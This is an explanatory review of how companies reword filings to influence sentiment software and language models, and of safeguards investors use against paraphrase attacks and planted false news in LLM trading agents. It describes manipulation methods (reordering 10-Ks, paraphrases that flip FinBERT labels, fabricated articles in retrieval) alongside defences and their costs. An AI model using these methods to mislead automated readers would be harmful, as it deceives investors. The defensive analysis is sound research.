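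Writing for software is still the most likely explanation, partly because some executives admit to it. While chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, Luke Ellis received coaching on which words to avoid in case algorithms picked them up. Using voice-analysis software, Cao and colleagues also found that managers of companies with more automated readers sounded more positive on earnings calls. That evidence is weaker because it has no before-and-after comparison.

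### Did companies adapt to BERT?

Cao and colleagues also studied the release of BERT in 2018, which is more relevant to language-model analysts than their first event because BERT takes the context of words into account.

The SEC had stopped publishing its download logs in 2017, so the researchers used two other measures of machine readership. The first was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised jobs in AI. The second was the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where the company's investors had their headquarters. The second measure is cruder, but a company's writing can hardly have influenced it.

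Cao and colleagues then used a version of FinBERT to label the sentences in the MD&A sections of 10-Ks from 2016 to 2019, leaving out 2018. After BERT's release, the share of negative sentences fell more at companies with higher machine readership, by either measure. The draft doesn't put this in everyday terms, but its other results imply an extra drop of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of readership, or one or two sentences in a 10,000-word MD&A.

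This is much weaker evidence than the 2011 comparison. It covers only one year of filings after BERT's release, and many companies filed their 2019 reports within months of that release. The version of FinBERT that scored the filings dates from 2020, so no company could have tested a 2019 report on it before filing. The draft paper also doesn't include a check that the two groups of companies were following the same trend before 2018.

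The test also has no equivalent of the Harvard dictionary. A company that was still removing "declined" and "misstatement" to lower its count of negative dictionary words would probably also have had slightly fewer sentences that FinBERT labels negative. The drop could therefore be a continued response to the 2011 list. A fairer test would have checked whether FinBERT's scores improved more than dictionary scores did.

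The test doesn't separate changes in wording from changes in content. A drop in negative sentences could also mean that companies had less bad news, or left more of it out.

### The chatbot period

Companies receive advice to write for AI. George Mason University's *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2025) announces a *Harvard Business Review* article in which two of the university's accounting professors argue that managers need to "twice-groom" their public information now that AI models analyse it. *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, on the trade site Risk.net, describes a long-running contest in which executives seemed for a while to be outwitting sentiment software, until investors began turning to language models.

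Bloomberg Government reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. It doesn't name any of these companies or describe such a filing.

The article's best concrete example is Bradford Levy's class, where one group of students creates bias by reordering a 10-K and a second group tries to undo it. The exercise shows that the tactic needs no special access or training, but the article doesn't give any scores, so it is unclear how often either group succeeds.

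Keren Bar-Hava, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tried to measure the trend directly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, she describes having ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 MD&A sections, from 20 large US companies between 2021 and 2024. Each model gave two scores from 0 to 5:

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| AI orientation | keywords, structured formatting, an impersonal and consistent tone |
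| Possible manipulation | upbeat language despite poor results, missing performance figures, vague ambitions, repeated positive words |

The orientation scores rose steadily over the four years, and the manipulation scores were higher at companies with losses or worsening cash flow. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high on both.

60% of 20 companies is only 12, and the scores don't show why a company wrote as it did. Structured, impersonal prose can also come from a lawyer who wants a tidy document, or from a chatbot. Some of the later increase may therefore come from companies using AI to write their reports, whoever they expect to read them.

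The link between manipulation and poor results is partly built into the scoring. Upbeat language counts as a warning sign when results are poor, so a company in trouble gets a higher manipulation score than a healthy one for the same cheerful sentence. Bar-Hava reports that the two models usually agreed, but they could agree because they share tendencies. She also treats their disagreements as useful warnings about ambiguous text, so neither agreement nor disagreement would count against the method. A comparison with human judges would have been more convincing.

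No published study appears to have shown that companies now optimise their text against a specific language model, and this would be hard to show from the outside. After 2011, researchers knew which words to look for because the word list was public. A company that revises a draft until ChatGPT rates it favourably leaves no comparable pattern, and the rejected drafts stay private. Some companies probably do this, since the tools are cheap and the incentive is clear, but nobody knows how many do or whether it works.

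### Saying less instead of rewording

A company can also leave bad news out. In the earlier example of a 40-sentence earnings release with a score of 0.10, rewording one negative sentence so that FinBERT labels it neutral raises the score to 0.125, while deleting the sentence raises it to 0.128. The gains are almost equal, but only deletion takes information away from investors.

In theory, investors assume that a company withholding a forecast has a bad one, so every company except the very worst gains by publishing. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues argue that AI weakens this pressure to publish because a model may invent an answer when a company has said nothing, which can hide the company's silence.

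In their model, a manager knows the company's true prospects and either reports them honestly or stays silent. A person or an AI then processes the result for investors. The AI never misses a report, but when there is none, it produces a random figure that investors can't tell from a real one. Investors know this can happen, so they discount even genuine reports that come through the AI.

Suppose that prospects range evenly from a 10% fall in profit to a 10% rise, that people never miss a report, and that a person and an AI are equally likely to process it. The turning point is a company that expects a fall of 4.1%:

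| What the company does | Investors' average estimate through a person | Investors' average estimate through an AI | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the 4.1% fall | −4.1% | −5.0% | −4.6% |
| Stays silent | −7.1% | −2.1% | −4.6% |

This company does equally well whether it reports or stays silent, and the 29% of companies with worse prospects do better by staying silent. Almost none would stay silent if only people processed reports, and half would if only AI did.

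The assumption about invented answers had some basis in 2022. Bertomeu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. For companies that had published no forecast, it made one up 61.5% of the time. But it also failed to give a forecast 23.3% of the time when a company had published one, and the AI in the theory never misses a report. The researchers were testing the model's memory, so an investor who gives a current model the actual earnings release should get far fewer invented forecasts.

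Researchers tested the theory on 1,252 US companies from 2021 to 2023. They assumed that managers would be more aware of AI if at least one analyst covering the company had technical skills or a technical degree. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, these companies became less likely to publish a forecast in a given quarter, relative to the others. The relative drop was 19.8% of the average rate. The two groups' trends had not clearly differed over the previous seven quarters.

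The timing fits the theory, but the effect is suspiciously large. In a survey that Bertomeu and colleagues cite, 46% of workers with technical degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. Such a small gap seems unlikely to reduce forecasts by a fifth. Companies with technical analysts may also differ in other ways. For example, they may be in technology industries whose outlook became harder to predict in 2023. The researchers acknowledge that the rise of AI may have changed these companies' business risks.

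The researchers also predicted a larger effect for complex companies, where a model has more unrelated material to confuse with real news. The effect was larger for companies with foreign operations, but not clearly larger for companies with more geographic segments.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT provides separate evidence that analysts use these tools. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian analysts' use of AI fell during the ban, and that they issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

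However, theory doesn't settle whether noisy processing makes companies disclose less. *Disclosure under noisy information processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) analyses a model in which investors see reports through error-prone intermediaries such as analysts and data providers. In this model, every company discloses when publishing costs little. The prediction therefore depends on what kind of errors a language model makes, and inventing reports is only one kind.

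### What a company gains and risks

Cao and colleagues also set out the incentives formally. In their model, the company chooses how much to brighten its tone, and its benefit is

k × share price − c × (tone)² − cost of making the filing easy for software to process

where k is how much managers gain from a higher price, and c is how costly exaggeration is to the company's reputation and in court. Because the cost rises with the square of the tone, the first bit of polish is almost free. Every company therefore brightens its tone a little, and few do it a lot, which fits the small effects in the filings. If c doubles and nothing else changes, the best amount of exaggeration halves.

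The model assumes that investors don't fully correct for the bias. If they learned to expect a certain amount of polish, they could subtract it, and companies would gain nothing on average. But a company that then wrote plainly would look worse than it was, so it might have to keep polishing to avoid that.

Companies with the most to gain seemed to adjust their wording more after 2011. At companies about to raise money from investors or lenders, the use of Loughran-McDonald words relative to Harvard words fell about a third more, though that difference could be due to chance. In industries with a high risk of lawsuits, it fell 40% less, which is firmer evidence that legal risk restrains companies.

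Companies that tailor their wording to machine readers may also lose credibility. The Loughran-McDonald score became worse at predicting share returns after 2011, which is consistent with investors learning less from companies' choice of words. But trading signals often weaken once researchers publish them, even when nobody manipulates the text.

US law allows some cheerful wording. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, such as "we are excited about our momentum", because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. A 1995 law also protects many forecasts if the company identifies them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings.

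Half-truths are riskier, because the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bars both false statements about important facts and true statements that mislead by leaving something out. If the invented company announced that one of its delayed plants had restarted, but didn't mention that it knew the other would stay shut for a year, investors might have a case. Complete silence is safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't sue under that part of the rule over an omission that doesn't make any of the company's statements misleading. The agency can still act if a company leaves out something that the SEC's filing rules require.

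Companies can get into trouble for exaggerating specific abilities, even when such claims are fashionable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) describes SEC warnings against "AI washing", or overstating what a company can do with AI, and links the resulting investor distrust to a rise in class-action lawsuits.

The law is therefore most lenient about wording that a sensible person would ignore but a model might not. In Khaybullina's experiment, a comment containing only optimism changed some small models' forecasts. Courts ask whether a statement would mislead a reasonable investor, and it is unclear how they would treat a statement that misled only the investor's software.

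## Which safeguards reduce the effect, and what do they cost?

Because the law permits so much optimistic wording, investors mostly have to protect their own models. They can retrain a model, clean up the text it receives, ask it the same question in different ways or check its sources. A safeguard that works against one kind of influence may do nothing against another. For instance, a filter for invented news will let through a true but flattering sentence. Most safeguards also require extra computing, and some remove useful information along with the spin.

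### Making a classifier harder to fool

Leippold and Turetken show that paraphrases change many of FinBERT's and FinGPT's labels. They propose three defences, listed by tommijohnsen: training the classifier on such paraphrases, combining models with different designs, and converting sentences to a standard form before classifying them. The evidence on how well these work comes from other studies.

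The first defence is adversarial training. A developer collects paraphrases that fool the classifier, gives each one the label of the original sentence, and trains the classifier on them. The developer would label "The company's net loss fell" as positive, so the classifier would have to learn that "fell" is good news next to "loss".

Schwab and Kriebel tried this on models that predict loan defaults from borrowers' descriptions. The models became more robust without becoming less accurate, and lenders mispriced fewer loans. *Explaining to defend* (2026), also about peer-to-peer lending, reports that a different defence likewise preserved accuracy on unaltered data. Both results are encouraging, but a company's report covers far more than a loan description, so the training might need many more examples.

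Reducing the effect may not require elaborate safeguards. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) tested adversarial training on programs that detect AI-written text. Detectors trained only on ordinary text did much worse on text that a paraphrasing program had rewritten. Training on text paraphrased once largely solved this, even for text paraphrased twice, and training on the twice-paraphrased text added little. However, a retrained classifier will still have weak spots that a determined company could look for.

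Schwab and Kriebel also tested topic modelling, which represents a description by the subjects it covers instead of its exact words. The method was more stable and easier to interpret, but it would probably discard too much from an earnings release, because "revenue rose" and "revenue fell" are about the same subject.

Combining models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose an investor takes the majority label of three models, and rewording flips each model's label 30% of the time. If the flips are unrelated, the chance that at least two models flip is

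3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

At a flip rate of 10% per model, the same calculation gives 2.8%. Voting therefore helps most when each model is already fairly robust. In practice the flips will be related, since FinBERT and FinGPT both rely on verbs such as "rose" and "fell".

*FinSentLLM* (2025) shows that adding a less accurate model can still improve accuracy. It combines FinBERT with a general sentiment model and some extra signals about meaning. On sentences whose annotators all agreed, FinBERT alone was right 97.2% of the time and the combination 98.5%. Although the general model was right only about 70% of the time by itself, removing it lowered the combination's overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. These gains are for ordinary sentences, so they don't show how well the combination resists paraphrases chosen to fool it.

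The third defence would turn "The company's net loss fell" and "The company narrowed its net loss" into the same entry, such as "net loss: smaller", so the classifier would never receive the original verb. tommijohnsen considers this the hardest of the three because financial language has no agreed standard form. A language model could do the conversion, but it might drop a qualification, and the investor would be relying on two models instead of one.

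### Asking in more than one wording

An investor can test for framing effects by giving the model both versions of a fact in separate conversations, such as "the company kept 94% of its revenue" and "the company lost 6% of its revenue." If the verdicts differ, the investor knows not to rely on either.

The gaps Chandramouli and Gernand measured between gain and loss wording show roughly how often such a check would find a conflict. GPT-4.1's two answers would conflict about 62% of the time without extra information, but only about 4% of the time with four information cards. GPT-4o-mini's answers would conflict around two-thirds of the time even with four cards. The check would therefore leave few decisions unresolved for a capable model with enough information, but most of them unresolved for a weaker model.

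Averaging the two answers would settle those cases, but the right answer may not lie halfway between them. Putting both wordings in the same question may work better, and it needs only one run. In the study of high-stakes advice, stating both probabilities reduced the change rate to about the level of random variation.

Someone also has to write the second version without changing the facts. Chandramouli and Gernand used Claude Opus 5.5 to paraphrase four short scenarios, then checked that every number and the gain or loss wording matched the original. An investor with thousands of filings would have to trust a program to do that checking.

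### Changing how the model processes a decision

Hwang and colleagues tried to remove framing effects inside the model. Their method, VALIGN, doesn't retrain the model. It combines an instruction with changes to the model's internal vectors while it processes the text. The instruction tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its core values guide it. The method then changes one vector, *h*, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers:

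h′ = (h + αw) − Σᵢ [(h + αw)·vᵢ] vᵢ

Here *w* is a direction that the researchers extracted by asking the model what values it bases decisions on, and α sets how strongly to push the vector that way. The vectors moved most along the four directions vᵢ when a scenario's timing or vividness changed, and the subtraction removes any movement along them. If a vector were (3, 4) and framing affected only the first number, the subtraction would leave (0, 4) however much framing had changed that number.

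The table shows the share of decisions that changed when the framing changed, averaged over all the kinds of framing in the study:

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Telling the models to be objective made their decisions change more often with the framing, as did asking them to explain their reasoning before deciding. But each decision had only two options, so random answers would change half the time. Rates this close to 50% suggest that the instruction made the models erratic in general, not just more sensitive to framing.

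VALIGN lowered the flip rate in all three models, though only slightly in Mistral. Llama's flip rate fell to 13.2%, which is below the 18% to 23% of its decisions that plain paraphrases changed without any safeguard. VALIGN therefore seems to make the model less sensitive to any change in the text, which helps an investor only if the model still responds when the facts change.

Leaving out the subtraction also made Llama easier to sway than it was with no safeguard. When Hwang and colleagues did this, framing a consequence as immediate or distant changed 45.6% of its decisions, compared with 30.2% without any safeguard. VALIGN also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so investors can't use it on commercial chatbots. Its effect on investment decisions is unknown, because none of the dilemmas involved investing.

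### Deleting opinions

*Fin-Bias* tested whether deleting opinions from a report before the model receives it reduces herding. The researchers removed every sentence containing a word marked as strongly subjective in an existing list of several thousand opinion-bearing words. They measured accuracy as the share of ratings that matched the stock's later performance.

| Model | Full report | Analyst's rating removed | All strongly subjective sentences removed |
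|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.0% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4 | 33.0% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33.0% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 34.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.4% | 27.5% | 34.9% |

*Fin-Bias* reports a typical gain of 2 to 4 percentage points for open models, compared with removing only the rating. Some models gained more. Llama 3 8B gained about 7 points, but most of that made up for what it had lost when the rating was removed, and its gain over the full report was only 1.5 points.

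These gains may come from answering "neutral" more often rather than from better judgment. Neutral was the correct label for 40% of the reports and bullish for 30%, so a model that can't predict returns gains 1 point for every 10% of its answers that it switches from bullish to neutral. Deleting an analyst's enthusiastic sentences could easily cause that switch. Even with the filter, none of the 19 models did as well as a program that always answers "neutral".

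The filter also deletes facts. In the paper's example, a report on the software company Oracle, it removed a list of the company's products and a sentence about its customer support. It also removed the sentence explaining what Oracle would get from its deal with TikTok, but kept a description of TikTok as "virally popular". A word list can't separate sentences that are mainly opinion from those that are mainly fact, so the filter has some of the same weaknesses as a dictionary count.

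Training can reduce herding without deleting anything from the reports an investor later gives the model. *Fin-Bias* trained three small models to prefer reasoning that disregards the analyst's opinion over reasoning that follows it. Accuracy rose to 38.2% for Qwen3-8B and 37.1% for Llama 3 8B, about 2 points higher than with the filter. But the preferred answers were written using the stock's actual performance, so the models may have learned something about which stocks did well in addition to learning to ignore analysts.

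### Comparing the full text with the facts alone

An investor can also keep the full text and use a stripped-down version only for comparison. Suppose the invented company from earlier describes its quarter like this:

> We delivered a resilient third quarter, keeping 94% of last year's revenue, or $470 million. Temporary delays at two plants explain most of the difference. We remain confident in our outlook for full-year revenue about 4% lower than last year. Reflecting our financial strength, the board kept the quarterly dividend unchanged.

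First, a model extracts the figures, commitments and explanations, along with how certain each one is:

| Item | What the passage states |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $470 million, or 94% of last year's (6% lower) |
| Explanation | Delays at two plants caused most of the decline |
| Full-year revenue | The company expects it to be about 4% lower |
| Dividend | The board kept it unchanged |
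| Unsupported claim | The delays are temporary |

The table shows the revenue change in both wordings, so neither has the advantage. It keeps "most" and "about", which affect the meaning, and leaves out "resilient", "confident" and "financial strength", which add no checkable facts.

In fresh conversations, the model then forecasts next quarter's revenue from four versions of the text. The results might look like this:

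| What the model receives | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| The table without the unsupported claim | $478 million |
| The same facts in plain prose | $480 million |
| Plain prose that also calls the delays temporary | $483 million |
| The company's own passage | $486 million |

The company's passage raises the forecast by $8 million compared with the bare facts, but only $3 million of that comes from flattering phrasing. Switching from a table to prose adds $2 million, and the claim that the delays are temporary adds the other $3 million. The investor can ask the company to support that claim.

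The investor would need many runs to be sure of this. If single forecasts vary with a standard deviation of $5 million, the typical error in the difference between two averages of ten runs is about $2.2 million, so a $3 million effect could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs of each version, the error falls to about $0.7 million, but the check then requires 400 forecasts for one short passage. An investor might therefore run it only for companies close to the line between two ratings.

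The check also depends on the extraction. If the model leaves out a caveat, as the summaries of earnings calls and filings often did, the gap will partly measure missing information instead of spin. An investor who always replaces the full text with the table may also lose information carried by tone, although tone added little to the company's figures in Matera's study of earnings calls. Nobody appears to have measured how well this check works on real filings.

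It also can't detect a false claim. If the company had invented a $200 million contract, the contract would appear in the table like any other.

### Checking sources and dividing the work

Wang and Saxena argue that a false report can look exactly like a true one, so a trading agent needs evidence from outside the text. It could check who published a report and whether independent outlets confirm it. Their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems found none that did both. Such checks take time, and a share price may move before a second outlet confirms a true story. They also don't protect against a company's own spin, because an earnings release does come from the company.

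An agent could instead distrust reports that name a source or sound urgent, since those features made false news more effective, but genuine breaking news also has them.

Wang and Saxena also tested whether dividing the work among several agents helps. In the most successful arrangement, analyst agents process the same news from three viewpoints and report to a trader agent, which decides. They compared this with a chain, in which agents pass their work along, and a debate among equals.

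| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false news | Compared with the same arrangement's normal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts report to a trader | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Chain | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Debate | 74.5% | 83.5% |

The first column of figures compares each decision with what a single agent would normally do. An arrangement that rarely trades could look safe by that measure, so Wang and Saxena also compared each arrangement's decisions with those it made without false news, and the ranking stayed the same. But the normal decisions covered only eight stocks, and the best arrangement and the single agent each traded only one of them.

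The false story still appeared in the analysts' reports, but the trader's final decision stopped it from having an effect. Extra agents therefore help only if one of them weighs the others' reports well. They also add cost and delay, which matter to a fund that trades on breaking news.

More cautious trading instructions also helped. False news changed 55% of decisions under medium settings and 28% under conservative ones. The entire reduction came from three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, where the rate fell to zero. The rate was 70% under both settings for the two stocks it would have bought.

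### Filtering the news or splitting it up

Zhang and Stadie measured the drawbacks of two other defences more thoroughly. With filtering, the model judges each of the five news passages separately and discards any it considers fabricated. With split retrieval, the investor divides the news archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each, and takes the median.

Using the median limits the effect of one false article because the article can reach only one of the eight forecasts. Suppose the forecasts for a share's return are 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 3%. If a false article turns one of the 3% forecasts into −10%, the average drops from about 2.1% to 0.5%, but the median stays at 2%.

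| Defence | Opposing forecasts reversed, before and after | Normal decisions changed by the defence | Normal decisions changed by a plain repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 74% → 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Split retrieval | 82% → 14% | 21% | 9% |

Filtering and split retrieval both brought the reversal rate down to roughly what Zhang and Stadie found when no false article was present. As a side effect, filtering raised the share of changed decisions about 9 percentage points above that of a plain repeat run, and split retrieval raised it about 12.

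Neither defence measurably lowered the accuracy of the forecasts on normal days, but the test couldn't detect a loss of a few points. Filtering made the system's forecasts much less confident, and only 37% of its confident forecasts remained confident and in the same direction. The filter also removed 47% of genuine breaking stories, which are often the reason an investor follows the news. Split retrieval kept those stories but reduced the system's response to them by about a third.

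Using both defences together changed 29% of normal decisions and discarded 39% of genuine news. It took 48 model calls per forecast instead of one, because each of the eight parts needs five judgments and one forecast. Someone who knows about the defences can still get past them, even when they are combined, but this takes more effort.

Many investors can't combine split retrieval with the filter, because split retrieval works only if they control the news archive. A system that searches the open web has to rely on the filter alone.
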